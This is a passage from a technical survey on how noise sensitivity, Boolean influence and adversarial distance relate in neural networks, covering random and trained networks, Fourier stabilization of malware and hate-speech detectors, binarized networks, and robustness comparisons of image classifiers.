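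Training makes weights depend on one another. As a simple stand-in for this, Jonasson and colleagues gave the weights leaving each neuron a common correlation. Deep networks are stable again if this correlation approaches 1 fast enough as n grows, because the neurons in a layer become near copies of each other, but remain sensitive if it approaches 1 more slowly. These conditions, too, describe very large n. At n = 10,000, the condition for sensitivity would require a negative correlation, which the model excludes. Jonasson and colleagues do not expect real training to produce correlations of this form.

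The convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, and the stride is the distance between neighbouring positions. When each neuron takes the majority of three neighbours in the layer below, the network is stable at stride 1 and sensitive at stride 2 or more.

The stride-1 network is stable because its output usually depends on a few bits near the centre of the input, which random noise seldom flips, but the same dependence makes it easy to attack. Two equal adjacent bits keep their value in every later layer, so the output is the value of the equal pair nearest the centre. For three quarters of inputs, that pair includes the central bit. An adversary can change the output by setting the central bit and a neighbour to the opposite value. This takes at most two flips however long the input is, so the network is nearly as fragile as a dictator.

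### Spiking networks and the limits of adding up probabilities

Neurons in a spiking network accumulate input over several time steps and fire when the total crosses a threshold. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok proved that wide random networks of this kind are stable on average in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025). If two n-bit inputs differ in up to about √n bits, and the choice of bits does not depend on the weights, the network very probably assigns both to the same class. Most of the Fourier weight therefore lies at degrees that are low compared with n.

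This does not show that the nearest differently classified string is √n flips away. Exponentially many strings lie within that distance, and the bound on the probability that a given one has a different class shrinks only as a power of n. The sum of these bounds can exceed 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. De Palma and colleagues could bound the distance to the nearest such string because their Gaussian calculation gives each nearby string an exponentially small probability of having a different class. Araya and colleagues leave the adversarial distance of spiking networks as an open problem.

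They also trained three-layer spiking networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Training lowered noise sensitivity on both, more so on MNIST. However, they tested only random perturbations.

### Transformers and sets of measure zero

In a transformer, attention averages information over all positions, so flipping one bit tends to have less effect in a longer input. Layer normalization, which divides a position's values by their spread, can magnify the effect if the spread is close to zero. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that this magnification is rare for random parameters. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large length N, a random transformer with width D and L layers has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) input strings on which no single bit flip changes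 the decision. An output counts as a decision only if it is at least a fixed margin above or below zero.

Practical implementations of layer normalization usually add a small constant to the denominator, which limits how much the layer can magnify small differences. For any fixed parameters, flipping one input bit then changes the output by at most a constant divided by the input length N. Once the input is long enough, the transformer therefore cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin.

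For parity and dictators, every input has a bit whose flip changes the output, so a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute them on long inputs. The parameters that succeed have measure zero, which means they occupy no volume in the space with one dimension per parameter, just as a line has no area in a plane. Such parameters can exist, but a random draw has probability 0 of hitting them.

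The statement concerns parameters that work at arbitrarily large lengths. At a fixed length, the set of suitable parameters can have positive volume. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, and the transformers perfectly learned the function that returns the first bit.

The theorem is a weak robustness guarantee. A string that resists any single flip may not resist two, and the theorem guarantees single-flip resistance for only a vanishing share of the 2^N strings. For a transformer with six layers and width 512, the guaranteed number of resistant strings exceeds 2^N until N reaches about 310, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs.

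The simulations show a much stronger effect. Kövér and colleagues drew random transformers with two to six layers under four common initialization schemes and measured their sensitivity on strings of 100 bits. The vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near 0. But a network that assigns almost every string to the same class would produce the same result, so these measurements alone do not show that a network robustly separates two sizeable classes.

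### Random flips as a predictor of chosen flips

Within one random ReLU network, an input's sensitivity to noise predicts its adversarial distance. Both depend on how far the output φ(x) is from zero, so the inputs whose classification noise changes most easily are also those nearest the boundary. De Palma and colleagues confirmed in simulation that adversarial distance rises in proportion to the size of the output, and the relation remained linear after training on MNIST. Across random networks of the same kind, the formulas give a ratio of about 250 random bit flips to one chosen flip for 10,000-bit inputs.

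That rate does not carry over to other functions.

| Function on about 10,000 bits | Average number of random flips that changes the output | Average adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
| Class assigned by coin toss | 2 | 1 |
| Majority | 2,500 | 40 |
| Random ReLU network | 3,300 | 13 |
| Dictator | 5,000 | 1 |

The average number of random flips tends to n/4 for majority and is about n/2 for a dictator, because the one bit that determines a dictator's output is equally likely to be at any position in the random order.

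A low number of random flips reliably indicates fragility, as high noise sensitivity does. A high number is compatible with anything from 1 to 40 chosen flips, and in the last three rows, functions that withstand more random flips take fewer chosen flips to change. An evaluator could convert one number into the other only after establishing that the trained network still resembles a random one. Training can produce the function in the last row, as it did when transformers learned to return the first bit.

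## Changing a network's influences directly: experiments on malware and hate-speech detectors

If a trained network depends heavily on a few input bits, one can edit its weights to spread influence over more bits, then attack the network before and after the edit. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021) did this with detectors of malicious PDF files and hate speech in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*. Their method, Fourier stabilization, replaces the weights of selected neurons with values derived from Boolean Fourier coefficients and needs no retraining.

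### The neuron problem

A neuron with a sign activation returns h(x) = sign(w·x − θ), where w·x is the weighted sum of n input bits and θ is a threshold. The points where w·x = θ form a plane that separates the two outputs. Raviv and colleagues measure the neuron's robustness by the average ℓ1 distance from a uniformly random input to this plane. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, so flipping a bit from −1 to +1 moves the input by 2, and erasing it (setting it to 0) moves the input by 1.

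The shortest way to reach the plane is to change only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the distance is |w·x − θ| divided by that absolute weight. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change the neuron's decisions, so we can assume that the largest absolute weight is 1.

The goal is to find new weights v, whose largest absolute value is again 1, that maximize the average of (v·x − θ)·h(x). This is the average distance to the new plane, counted as negative for inputs that the new plane puts on the wrong side. The threshold θ stays fixed because moving it far away would make the distance arbitrarily large but produce a neuron that always returns the same output.

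By the definition of the Fourier coefficients,

E[(v·x − θ)·h(x)] = v₁ĥ₁ + … + vₙĥₙ − θ·ĥ_∅

where ĥᵢ is the coefficient of the single bit xᵢ and ĥ_∅ is the average output. Each vᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and appears in only one term, so the best choice is the sign of ĥᵢ. That is also the sign of wᵢ, because raising xᵢ pushes the weighted sum in the direction of wᵢ. No one has to compute any Fourier coefficients, then: for bit flips, stabilization replaces each weight with its sign.

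The maximum is |ĥ₁| + … + |ĥₙ| − θ·ĥ_∅. The old neuron's average distance is at most this maximum, because the old weights were among the candidates. The new neuron's average distance is at least this value, because the minus signs can only lower the total.

### When more influence means more robustness

Flipping a given bit from −1 to +1 can move a threshold neuron's output in only one direction. The correlation between the bit and the output therefore counts every input on which the bit is pivotal, and nothing cancels. This makes the influence of bit i equal to |ĥᵢ|. With a threshold of zero, the maximum above is the total influence, and

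average distance of h ≤ I[h] ≤ average distance of the stabilized neuron

If the weights are already all ±1, stabilization changes nothing and the three quantities are equal. This is why the total influence and average lead of the majority of 101 bits were both 8.04.

A neuron with weights 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and threshold 0 shows that the three quantities can differ. Its average distance to the plane is 1.04 and its total influence is 1.375. Stabilization turns it into the majority of five bits, which has a value of 1.875 for both. A single flip could change the original neuron's output on 94% of inputs, compared with 62.5% for the majority.

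For these neurons, low influence is a sign of fragility, though people often take it as a sign of safety because an output that rarely responds to a bit seems hard to change. When the weights are ±1, total influence is the average number of bits that favour the neuron's decision minus the number that oppose it, and an adversary has to remove that surplus to change the decision. If k of the weights are ±1 and the rest are 0, the total influence and the average distance are both about 0.8√k. Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 raises both from about 8 to about 80, and also makes the neuron more sensitive to rare random flips.

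The equality requires a zero threshold. In general, the average distance for ±1 weights is I[h] − θ·ĥ_∅, and for a lopsided neuron the second term dominates. For example, the 20-word spam filter has a total influence of almost zero but an average distance of about 19.

For zero-threshold neurons, total influence limits the average distance to the plane, but only equal-sized weights guarantee that a neuron reaches that limit. For example, a zero-threshold neuron with 10,000 inputs of weight 1 and one of weight 101 has a total influence of about 49, yet flipping the heavy input changes the output on 69% of input vectors. A neuron with ±1 weights and the same total influence has about 3,700 inputs, and flipping any one of them changes the output on fewer than 3% of input vectors.

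### The price in accuracy

Stabilization changes a neuron's output on some inputs, a quarter of them for the five-bit neuron above. Raviv and colleagues prove an upper bound on this share. For a zero threshold, the bound depends on how far the neuron's total influence falls below that of the majority function. Even when the two are equal, the bound is about 1.4/√n, or 12% for a neuron with 135 inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee a small loss for detectors of the size they tested.

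They therefore stabilize only some neurons, all in the first layer, because later layers receive non-binary inputs. They rank these neurons by how much stabilizing each one would increase the average distance, then stabilize them in that order as long as validation accuracy stays above a chosen minimum. A variant that ranked neurons by the increase in distance per unit of accuracy lost did considerably worse.

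### Attacks on three detectors

The experiments used two-layer networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations and three datasets. PDFRate describes PDF files by 135 features of their metadata and content, such as file size and how often certain keywords occur. These features were converted to binary. Hidost has 658,763 PDF files and 961 binary features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the document's internal structure. The hate-speech data contains 33,776 posts from the social network Gab, with one bit for each of the 200 most common words.

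Raviv and colleagues attacked each network in two ways. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) repeatedly flips the bit with the greatest effect on the output. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from the nearest training example that the network misclassifies and works back towards the original input. This attack may also use values between −1 and +1. Robust accuracy is the network's accuracy on test inputs after an attack with a limited ℓ1 budget.

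The largest gain was on PDFRate. With a budget of 10, enough for five flips, the Brendel & Bethge attack reduced the original network's accuracy to nearly 0. After stabilization, robust accuracy was 70%, and accuracy on unaltered files was 98%. Under JSMA, robust accuracy rose from 0 to 60%. On Hidost, robust accuracy rose from nearly 0 to 60% under both attacks, and accuracy on unaltered files was still 99%.

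The effect on hate speech was much smaller. The best reported case is a rise from 30% to nearly 70% under the Brendel & Bethge attack, with an accuracy floor of 88% and a budget of 1. Adding or deleting a word counts as 2, so this budget is too small for even one real edit to a post.

In every case tested, stabilization also brought some improvement to networks that had already been through adversarial training, in which the training data includes attacked examples. After four passes of adversarial training, stabilization raised Hidost's robust accuracy at a budget of 24 (12 flips) from about 20% to 80%.

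### What caused the gain

These experiments ran the same attacks on the same network before and after a known edit, so the edit caused the difference in robust accuracy. The theory had also predicted the direction of that difference. When separately trained networks differ in robustness, the difference could have many causes, such as the data, the architecture or chance in training.

It is less certain that influence was the cause. Replacing weights with their signs changes the influences of the edited neurons, but it can also change how steeply their activations respond. If the original weights were much smaller than 1, the new weighted sums are much larger, and a sigmoid is almost flat at large sums. At a sum of 9, for example, the slope of the logistic function is about 0.0001. JSMA uses these slopes to choose its flips, so it could fail because they are uninformative, even though a successful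 change is close by. This is called gradient masking.

Two results suggest that masking is not the whole explanation. Robustness gains were similar under the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts on the far side of the boundary. Networks with ReLU activations, which do not flatten out for large positive sums, also became more robust on the two PDF datasets, though the gains were smaller, and they did not improve on hate speech. One could test for masking directly by shrinking the stabilized weights and thresholds by the same factor until the slopes match the original ones, which leaves each neuron's plane where it is.

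Earlier work on Android malware supports the idea that equal weights make a classifier harder to evade. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) penalized the largest absolute weight of a linear classifier during training, which tends to make the weights equal in size. An attacker then had to change more features to evade detection. The classifier can adapt to this constraint during training, whereas stabilization imposes it afterwards.

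The theory assumes uniform, independent bits, but the features of real PDF files are neither. Raviv and colleagues suggest transforming the features to make them uncorrelated and then splitting each at its mean, which gives uniform bits if the original features are jointly Gaussian. But each new bit then depends on many original features, so flipping one bit no longer corresponds to one edit of a file. Even without this transformation, changing the features produces a successful attack only if someone can build a working malicious file with the changed features.

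### Stronger attacks on binary features

The robust accuracies of 60% and 70% are upper limits, because a better search could succeed on inputs where these two attacks failed. Later work shows that such overestimates can be large. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) took a standard attack for real-valued inputs and rounded its results to binary Android features. The attack fooled an undefended network on 49% of samples with the better of two common rounding methods, and on 100% with their improved rounding.

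They also designed an attack for binary inputs and ran it against eight models and defences. The strongest defence had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier attacks with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack evaded it on 36% of samples with fewer than ten changed features, and on 95% with no limit. The 36% figure is the better measure of fragility, since unlimited changes can turn any sample into one that the detector accepts. Fourier stabilization was not among the eight, and its robustness to this attack is unknown.

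### Binarized networks: apparent robustness and exact counts

In a binarized neural network, the weights and activations are all ±1, which saves memory and computation. Its neurons already have the form that stabilization produces, so binarized networks should be unusually robust if the single-neuron result extends to whole networks. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that these networks resist some attacks better than ordinary networks and are no less robust in the worst case. Raviv and colleagues offer their analysis as a partial explanation.

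Some of this robustness came from gradient masking, a risk that Galloway and colleagues had pointed out. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found that binarized image classifiers kept much higher accuracy than ordinary networks under a standard attack, even with 20 random restarts. But an attack that did not use the network's gradients was more successful than one that did, a typical symptom of masking. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binarized networks, lists earlier findings both for and against their robustness.

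Exact methods avoid the problem because they do not depend on how good an attack is. A binarized network can be translated into a logical formula, which software can use to search for adversarial inputs or count them. Checking only whether an adversarial input exists anywhere is uninformative, since every non-constant classifier has two neighbouring inputs with different outputs. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found an adversarial input within seconds for every binarized network it tested.

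In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) instead compute a whole network's exact average adversarial distance over all possible inputs. Stabilization maximizes the same quantity for a single neuron. In their case study, two networks trained on the same handwritten digits were both very accurate but had very different average distances.

Approximate counting can also estimate influences. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) applied it to four binarized networks that predict income from census data. Changing only a person's marital status, gender or race altered the prediction for roughly 11% to 27% of all possible inputs, depending on the network and the feature. An adversary who could change that one feature would succeed on the same share of inputs.

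The same work compared plain networks with adversarially trained ones by counting the misclassified images within two flips of 30 test digits. The plain network had fewer misclassified images in 11 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the counts can be off by a factor of up to 1.8 and all but one of the differences were smaller than that.

More reliable counts are now practical for small networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports approximate counts for 827 of 960 robustness problems, compared with 41 for the earlier method, with certificates that a separate program can check. The allowed error is still a factor of 1.8.

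In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) count exactly how many images near a given image a network misclassifies, so their results allow a comparison of random and chosen changes to the same image. One of their networks classifies images of digits, each made of 100 black or white pixels, with 75% accuracy. About 4.1 million images lie within four pixel flips of a particular test image of a zero, and the network misclassifies at most 3% of them. It would therefore usually classify an image drawn at random from this set correctly, but an adversary can change its answer by flipping two pixels.

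## Comparisons of trained image classifiers: noise errors against adversarial distance

Exact counting works for small binarized networks, but not for networks that classify photographs. For these, researchers estimate the error rate in noise by sampling noisy copies of an image, and the adversarial distance by running an attack. They can then check whether the error rate predicts the distance across images or networks. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

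### The half-space formula

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the main case for a link between noise errors and adversarial distance in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images.

The argument starts from a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and the image lies at distance d from a plane beyond which every label is wrong. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the plane matters, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

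d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If the boundary of the error region is a plane, an error rate of 1% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 puts that plane 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the image. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for n pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so typical noise has a length of 5.54. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error. With only three values per image, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the plane.

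Without the assumption that the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate implies only that some error exists roughly 5.54 away, where the misclassified copies are. The other factor of 24 comes entirely from that assumption, and only experiments can establish whether trained networks have flat boundaries.

### Five networks against the line

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one with adversarial training. They also tested two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's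 loss (the penalty that training minimizes) while staying within a set distance of the image.

The formula predicts a distance of 2.33σ, and most of the results fell close to this. So within a network, images that withstand more noise also tend to lie farther from the boundary, as in De Palma and colleagues' random networks. The plots show medians over groups of 50 images, which hides some of the scatter between single images.

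One ImageNet example illustrates that scatter. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25. PGD found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The prediction used only the poodle errors, so it did not cover other wrong classes.

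The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. Noise training had more effect than adversarial training on the σ that a network tolerates, but less effect on the distance to its errors. Ranking these two networks by noise tolerance would therefore put them in the wrong order for adversarial distance.

The distance measurements are also uncertain because PGD can miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true distances. Ford and colleagues stopped the search at a distance of 1, so their measurements don't show how far the most robust images are from the boundary.

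### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

If the adversary starts from a noisy copy instead of the clean image, the formula still gives an upper bound for boundaries of any shape. The bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a continuous counterpart of Harper's theorem on Hamming balls in which half-spaces replace the balls. If a network misclassifies a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill a half-space.

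For any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of 0.23. Raising the median distance to 0.5 would require an error rate below three in ten million. When Ford and colleagues attacked noisy copies, all five networks came close to the limit on this distance. Training could therefore do little to move errors farther from noisy images without reducing the error rate in noise, and on CIFAR-10 most of the gain from adversarial training came from fewer errors in noise.

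The inequality, however, does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, because the clean image is not a typical noisy copy. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-sized images is correct everywhere within 5.71 of one particular image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise at σ = 0.1 crosses that sphere about 1% of the time, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts. A classifier can also have errors much closer to the clean image than the formula predicts, if they fill a region so small that noise almost never hits it. For clean images, the link between noise errors and adversarial distance therefore depends on how trained networks happen to behave.

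### Noise tests of published defences

If a defence moves the decision boundary away from images, it should usually improve accuracy in noise too. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Anish Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that these defences only deprived attacks of useful gradients. The noise test needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect its result, and running it before publication would have exposed the problem.

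But a defence can pass the noise test and still be weak against adversarial attacks. Training on noise improves accuracy in noise by design, and in these experiments it improved adversarial robustness only moderately.

A defence can also fail the noise test and still work against the attack it was built for. For example, a well-known adversarially trained network for MNIST digits withstands small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. When pepper noise hit pixels with probability 0.2, the accuracies were 28% and 81%. The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white, so a small change to a black pixel has no effect. But Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of black pixels past a threshold halfway to white.

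Adversarial distance also depends on how the change is measured. Many attacks on images limit the largest change to any single pixel value, and an adversary under that limit changes all the values at once. The distance to a plane then depends on the plane's orientation. For example, a plane may lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 image. If the classifier depends on one pixel value, the adversary must change that value by 0.23. If it weights all 3,072 values equally, the adversary only needs to change each by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256. The two classifiers have the same error rate in Gaussian noise at every σ. Equal weights are the worst choice against this adversary, although they protect a malware detector from an adversary limited in how many bits it can change.

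### Noise, fog and contrast

Corruption benchmarks cover much more than noise. CIFAR-10-C adds artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues measured their networks' accuracy on it, averaged over the severity levels.

| Training | All corruptions | Speckle noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
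| Ordinary | 76.3% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise (σ up to 0.1) | 81.2% | 91.1% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images with noise and glass blur but considerably lowered it on images with fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast level, it cut accuracy from 86% to 55%. The half-space argument explains the gain on noise, because Gaussian noise samples all directions around an image evenly. Fog and contrast changes move an image a long way in one direction, and a wider margin around the original may not extend that far.

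Noise sensitivity is therefore more closely related to adversarial distance than overall corruption robustness is, and studies that average over many corruptions can miss this relationship.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two attributes are independent. They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five groups of animals and tested them on ten common perturbations. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Four adversarially trained networks had average scores of 0.84 or 0.85, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network, so adversarial training seemed to have no effect on robustness to these perturbations.

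Adversarial training raised some of the separate scores and lowered others, and these changes cancelled in the average. The score rose from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to at least 0.91 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.78 or less on contrast. The noise results agree with those of Ford and colleagues.

The evidence for a link looks weaker in the reverse direction. A network trained on all ten perturbations scored 0.96 on Gaussian noise, but only 0.01 to 0.08 under attacks that used its own gradients, about the same as the ordinary network. These attacks defeated both networks almost completely, so a modest increase in distance would not have shown in the scores. Laugros and colleagues also used four attacks built on a different network. Scores were about 0.7 under three of them, so a difference would have been easier to see, but the extra training made no difference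 under these attacks either.

### Patch noise and vision transformers

Vasudeva and colleagues used a measure closer to influence to compare architectures. They divide an image into square patches, add Gaussian noise to a single patch and record whether the prediction changes. A network's sensitivity is the fraction of predictions that change across all patches and training images, which corresponds to total influence divided by n.

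On CIFAR-10, networks with similar training accuracy differed widely in sensitivity. It was 0.367 for DenseNet-121 and 0.083 for ResNet-18, both convolutional networks, but 0.005 and 0.0014 for two vision transformers, which treat image patches as a language model treats tokens. ConvMixer, which also works on patches but has no attention mechanism, had a sensitivity of 0.083, so dividing the image into patches does not by itself explain the transformers' low sensitivity. The gap was smaller among large networks pretrained on ImageNet, with 0.034 for a convolutional network and 0.019 for a transformer.

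The gap in sensitivity also depends on where the noise is added. With noise in one patch, ResNet-18 was more than 16 times as sensitive as the smaller-scale transformer that Vasudeva and colleagues call ViT-small. With weaker noise over the whole image, it was only about twice as sensitive (0.0172 against 0.0082). They prefer patch noise because it separates the architectures more clearly. That is reasonable for describing architectures, but a wider gap in sensitivity does not necessarily mean a wider gap in adversarial distance.

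Low patch sensitivity could mean that transformers spread their reliance over more of the image, rather than that their boundaries are farther away. Suppose two linear classifiers both have their boundary at distance 1 from an image with 64 patches, and noise with σ = 1 affects one patch at a time. If the first relies on only one patch, noise in that patch changes its output 16% of the time, so its sensitivity averaged over all patches is 0.0025. If the second relies equally on all 64, each patch contributes so little that its sensitivity is practically zero. An adversary needs a change of length 1 in both cases, and noise over the whole image affects both classifiers equally.

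On CIFAR-10-C, the two transformers were more accurate than the two convolutional networks on almost all of the 14 corruptions tested, including weather effects that don't resemble noise. Transformers and convolutional networks also differ in ways other than sensitivity, so comparing these four networks can't isolate its effect. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore also changed the sensitivity of ViT-small directly. They trained one version with noisy copies of images added to the training data, and another with a penalty whenever noise in a random patch changed the network's output. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, with the largest gains on noise and blur.

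This rules out architecture as an explanation, but it does not isolate sensitivity, because training a network on noisy images also trains it on a task much like the noise part of the test.

All of these are corruption tests, and neither the main experiments nor the additional vision experiments in the appendix include an adversarial attack. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that noise training would have increased the transformer's adversarial distance somewhat, but none of these experiments measured it.

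### Errors on clean images and errors near them

It is hard to tell whether a classifier's error on a photograph is excusable, because some photographs are ambiguous and some are mislabeled. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using artificial images of curves, which the classifier must sort by whether the curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 numbers generates each curve, and a program computes the correct label. They could estimate how close a curve was to the true boundary between the classes by adjusting those numbers until the correct label changed.

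A network trained on 66 million such images reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Its few mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the misclassified curves, 53% were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. An attack that changed the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. These adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on curves with large, obvious crossings.

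Clean test errors are therefore a poor guide to where adversarial examples are. This counts against the claim that adversarial examples are just the network's ordinary mistakes that lie close to the original images. It does not contradict Ford and colleagues, because their prediction starts from errors in noise. Kindermans and Staats' next experiment supports that prediction. They trained the same kind of network on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08, and its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%. The remaining adversarial errors were mostly hard cases close to the true boundary.

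The half-space formula fits this result. An attack of length 0.15 is 1.9 times σ, so if the boundary were flat, the attack would fail on every image for which the network misclassifies less than 3% of the noisy copies. The attack is also much shorter than the noise, which has a typical length of 4.8.

Noise training worked much better here than it had for Ford and colleagues on photographs. Kindermans and Staats had unlimited data with perfect labels, but they expect the defence to weaken as images grow. When they doubled the height and width of the images and doubled the size of the attack to match, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They reason that the region around the data that a network must learn grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so larger images need even more training data.

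### Correlations across hundreds of networks

The studies up to 2022 each compared a handful of networks. Since 2025, larger surveys have tested whether networks rank similarly on corruption robustness and adversarial robustness.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 public ImageNet classifiers. They measured adversarial robustness as accuracy under PGD and a simpler one-step attack, and corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark. They divided both by clean accuracy so that more accurate classifiers would not automatically score higher on both. The correlation between the two normalized measures was 0.01. If the networks were independent, a sample of 326 would rule out a correlation above about 0.12, but many of them are closely related.

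A correlation of zero over such a mixed collection can hide effects that cancel. Hesse and colleagues found that training on a larger dataset improved corruption robustness in particular but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers. Such a difference in data lowers the correlation even if noise tolerance and adversarial distance increase together among networks with the same training. ImageNet-C also averages over fog, contrast and other corruptions for which Ford and colleagues found no benefit from adversarial training. Even the file format affects the score. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network was 57% accurate in the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, where JPEG compression had slightly altered the same noise.

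Someone choosing between public models can learn almost nothing from an ImageNet-C score about which one is harder to attack.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. They found that a network's average score on a set of engineering benchmarks was only weakly related to its accuracy under attack. The benchmarks cover distortions such as reduced contrast, as well as unfamiliar kinds of images. The average score explained at most 27% of the variance in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. Correlations for individual benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Among the best predictors were tests of whether a network classifies objects by shape rather than texture, which involve no noise.

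The relation also depended on the strength of the attack. Hoak and colleagues limited the change per pixel value to a quarter, a half or one brightness level, far less than usual, so that the networks' accuracies would differ instead of all dropping to zero. The average engineering score was a statistically significant predictor at the two smaller sizes but not at the largest. They also excluded seven networks with a front end modelled on the visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them, and they suspect that gradient masking had inflated earlier reports of those networks' robustness.

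Attack strength also complicates a more controlled experiment. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied only the width of an internal bottleneck in otherwise similar vision transformers. As the bottleneck narrowed to a fifth of its full relative width, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness was low at every width. This is good evidence that corruption accuracy can change substantially without a similar change in adversarial robustness. But if an attack defeats nearly every version of a network, the result cannot show whether adversarial distances smaller than the attack's size also stayed the same. Measuring the distance for each image, as Ford and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but none of the large surveys did so.

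### Measures between the average and the worst case

Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, which is a stricter requirement than good average accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, made this kind of requirement a training goal. A network is probabilistically robust on an image if it is correct for most perturbations within a set, for example 99% of them, rather than for all. Training for this goal took considerably less computation than adversarial training.

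*PRBench* (2025) compares 13 training methods on probabilistic and adversarial robustness. It finds that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness too, although it optimizes only for the worst case. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that the link is stronger in one direction. Moving the decision boundary away from images usually reduces errors in noise. Reducing errors in noise also moves the boundary away, but the size of this effect varies from small on photographs to large on Kindermans and Staats' curves.

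A finer scale makes it possible to see where the ranking of networks changes. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed raising the loss on each random perturbation to the power q, averaging, and taking the q-th root:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst perturbation counts. The measure was computed for three CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 0.03. The last column gives the loss under a PGD attack.

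| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

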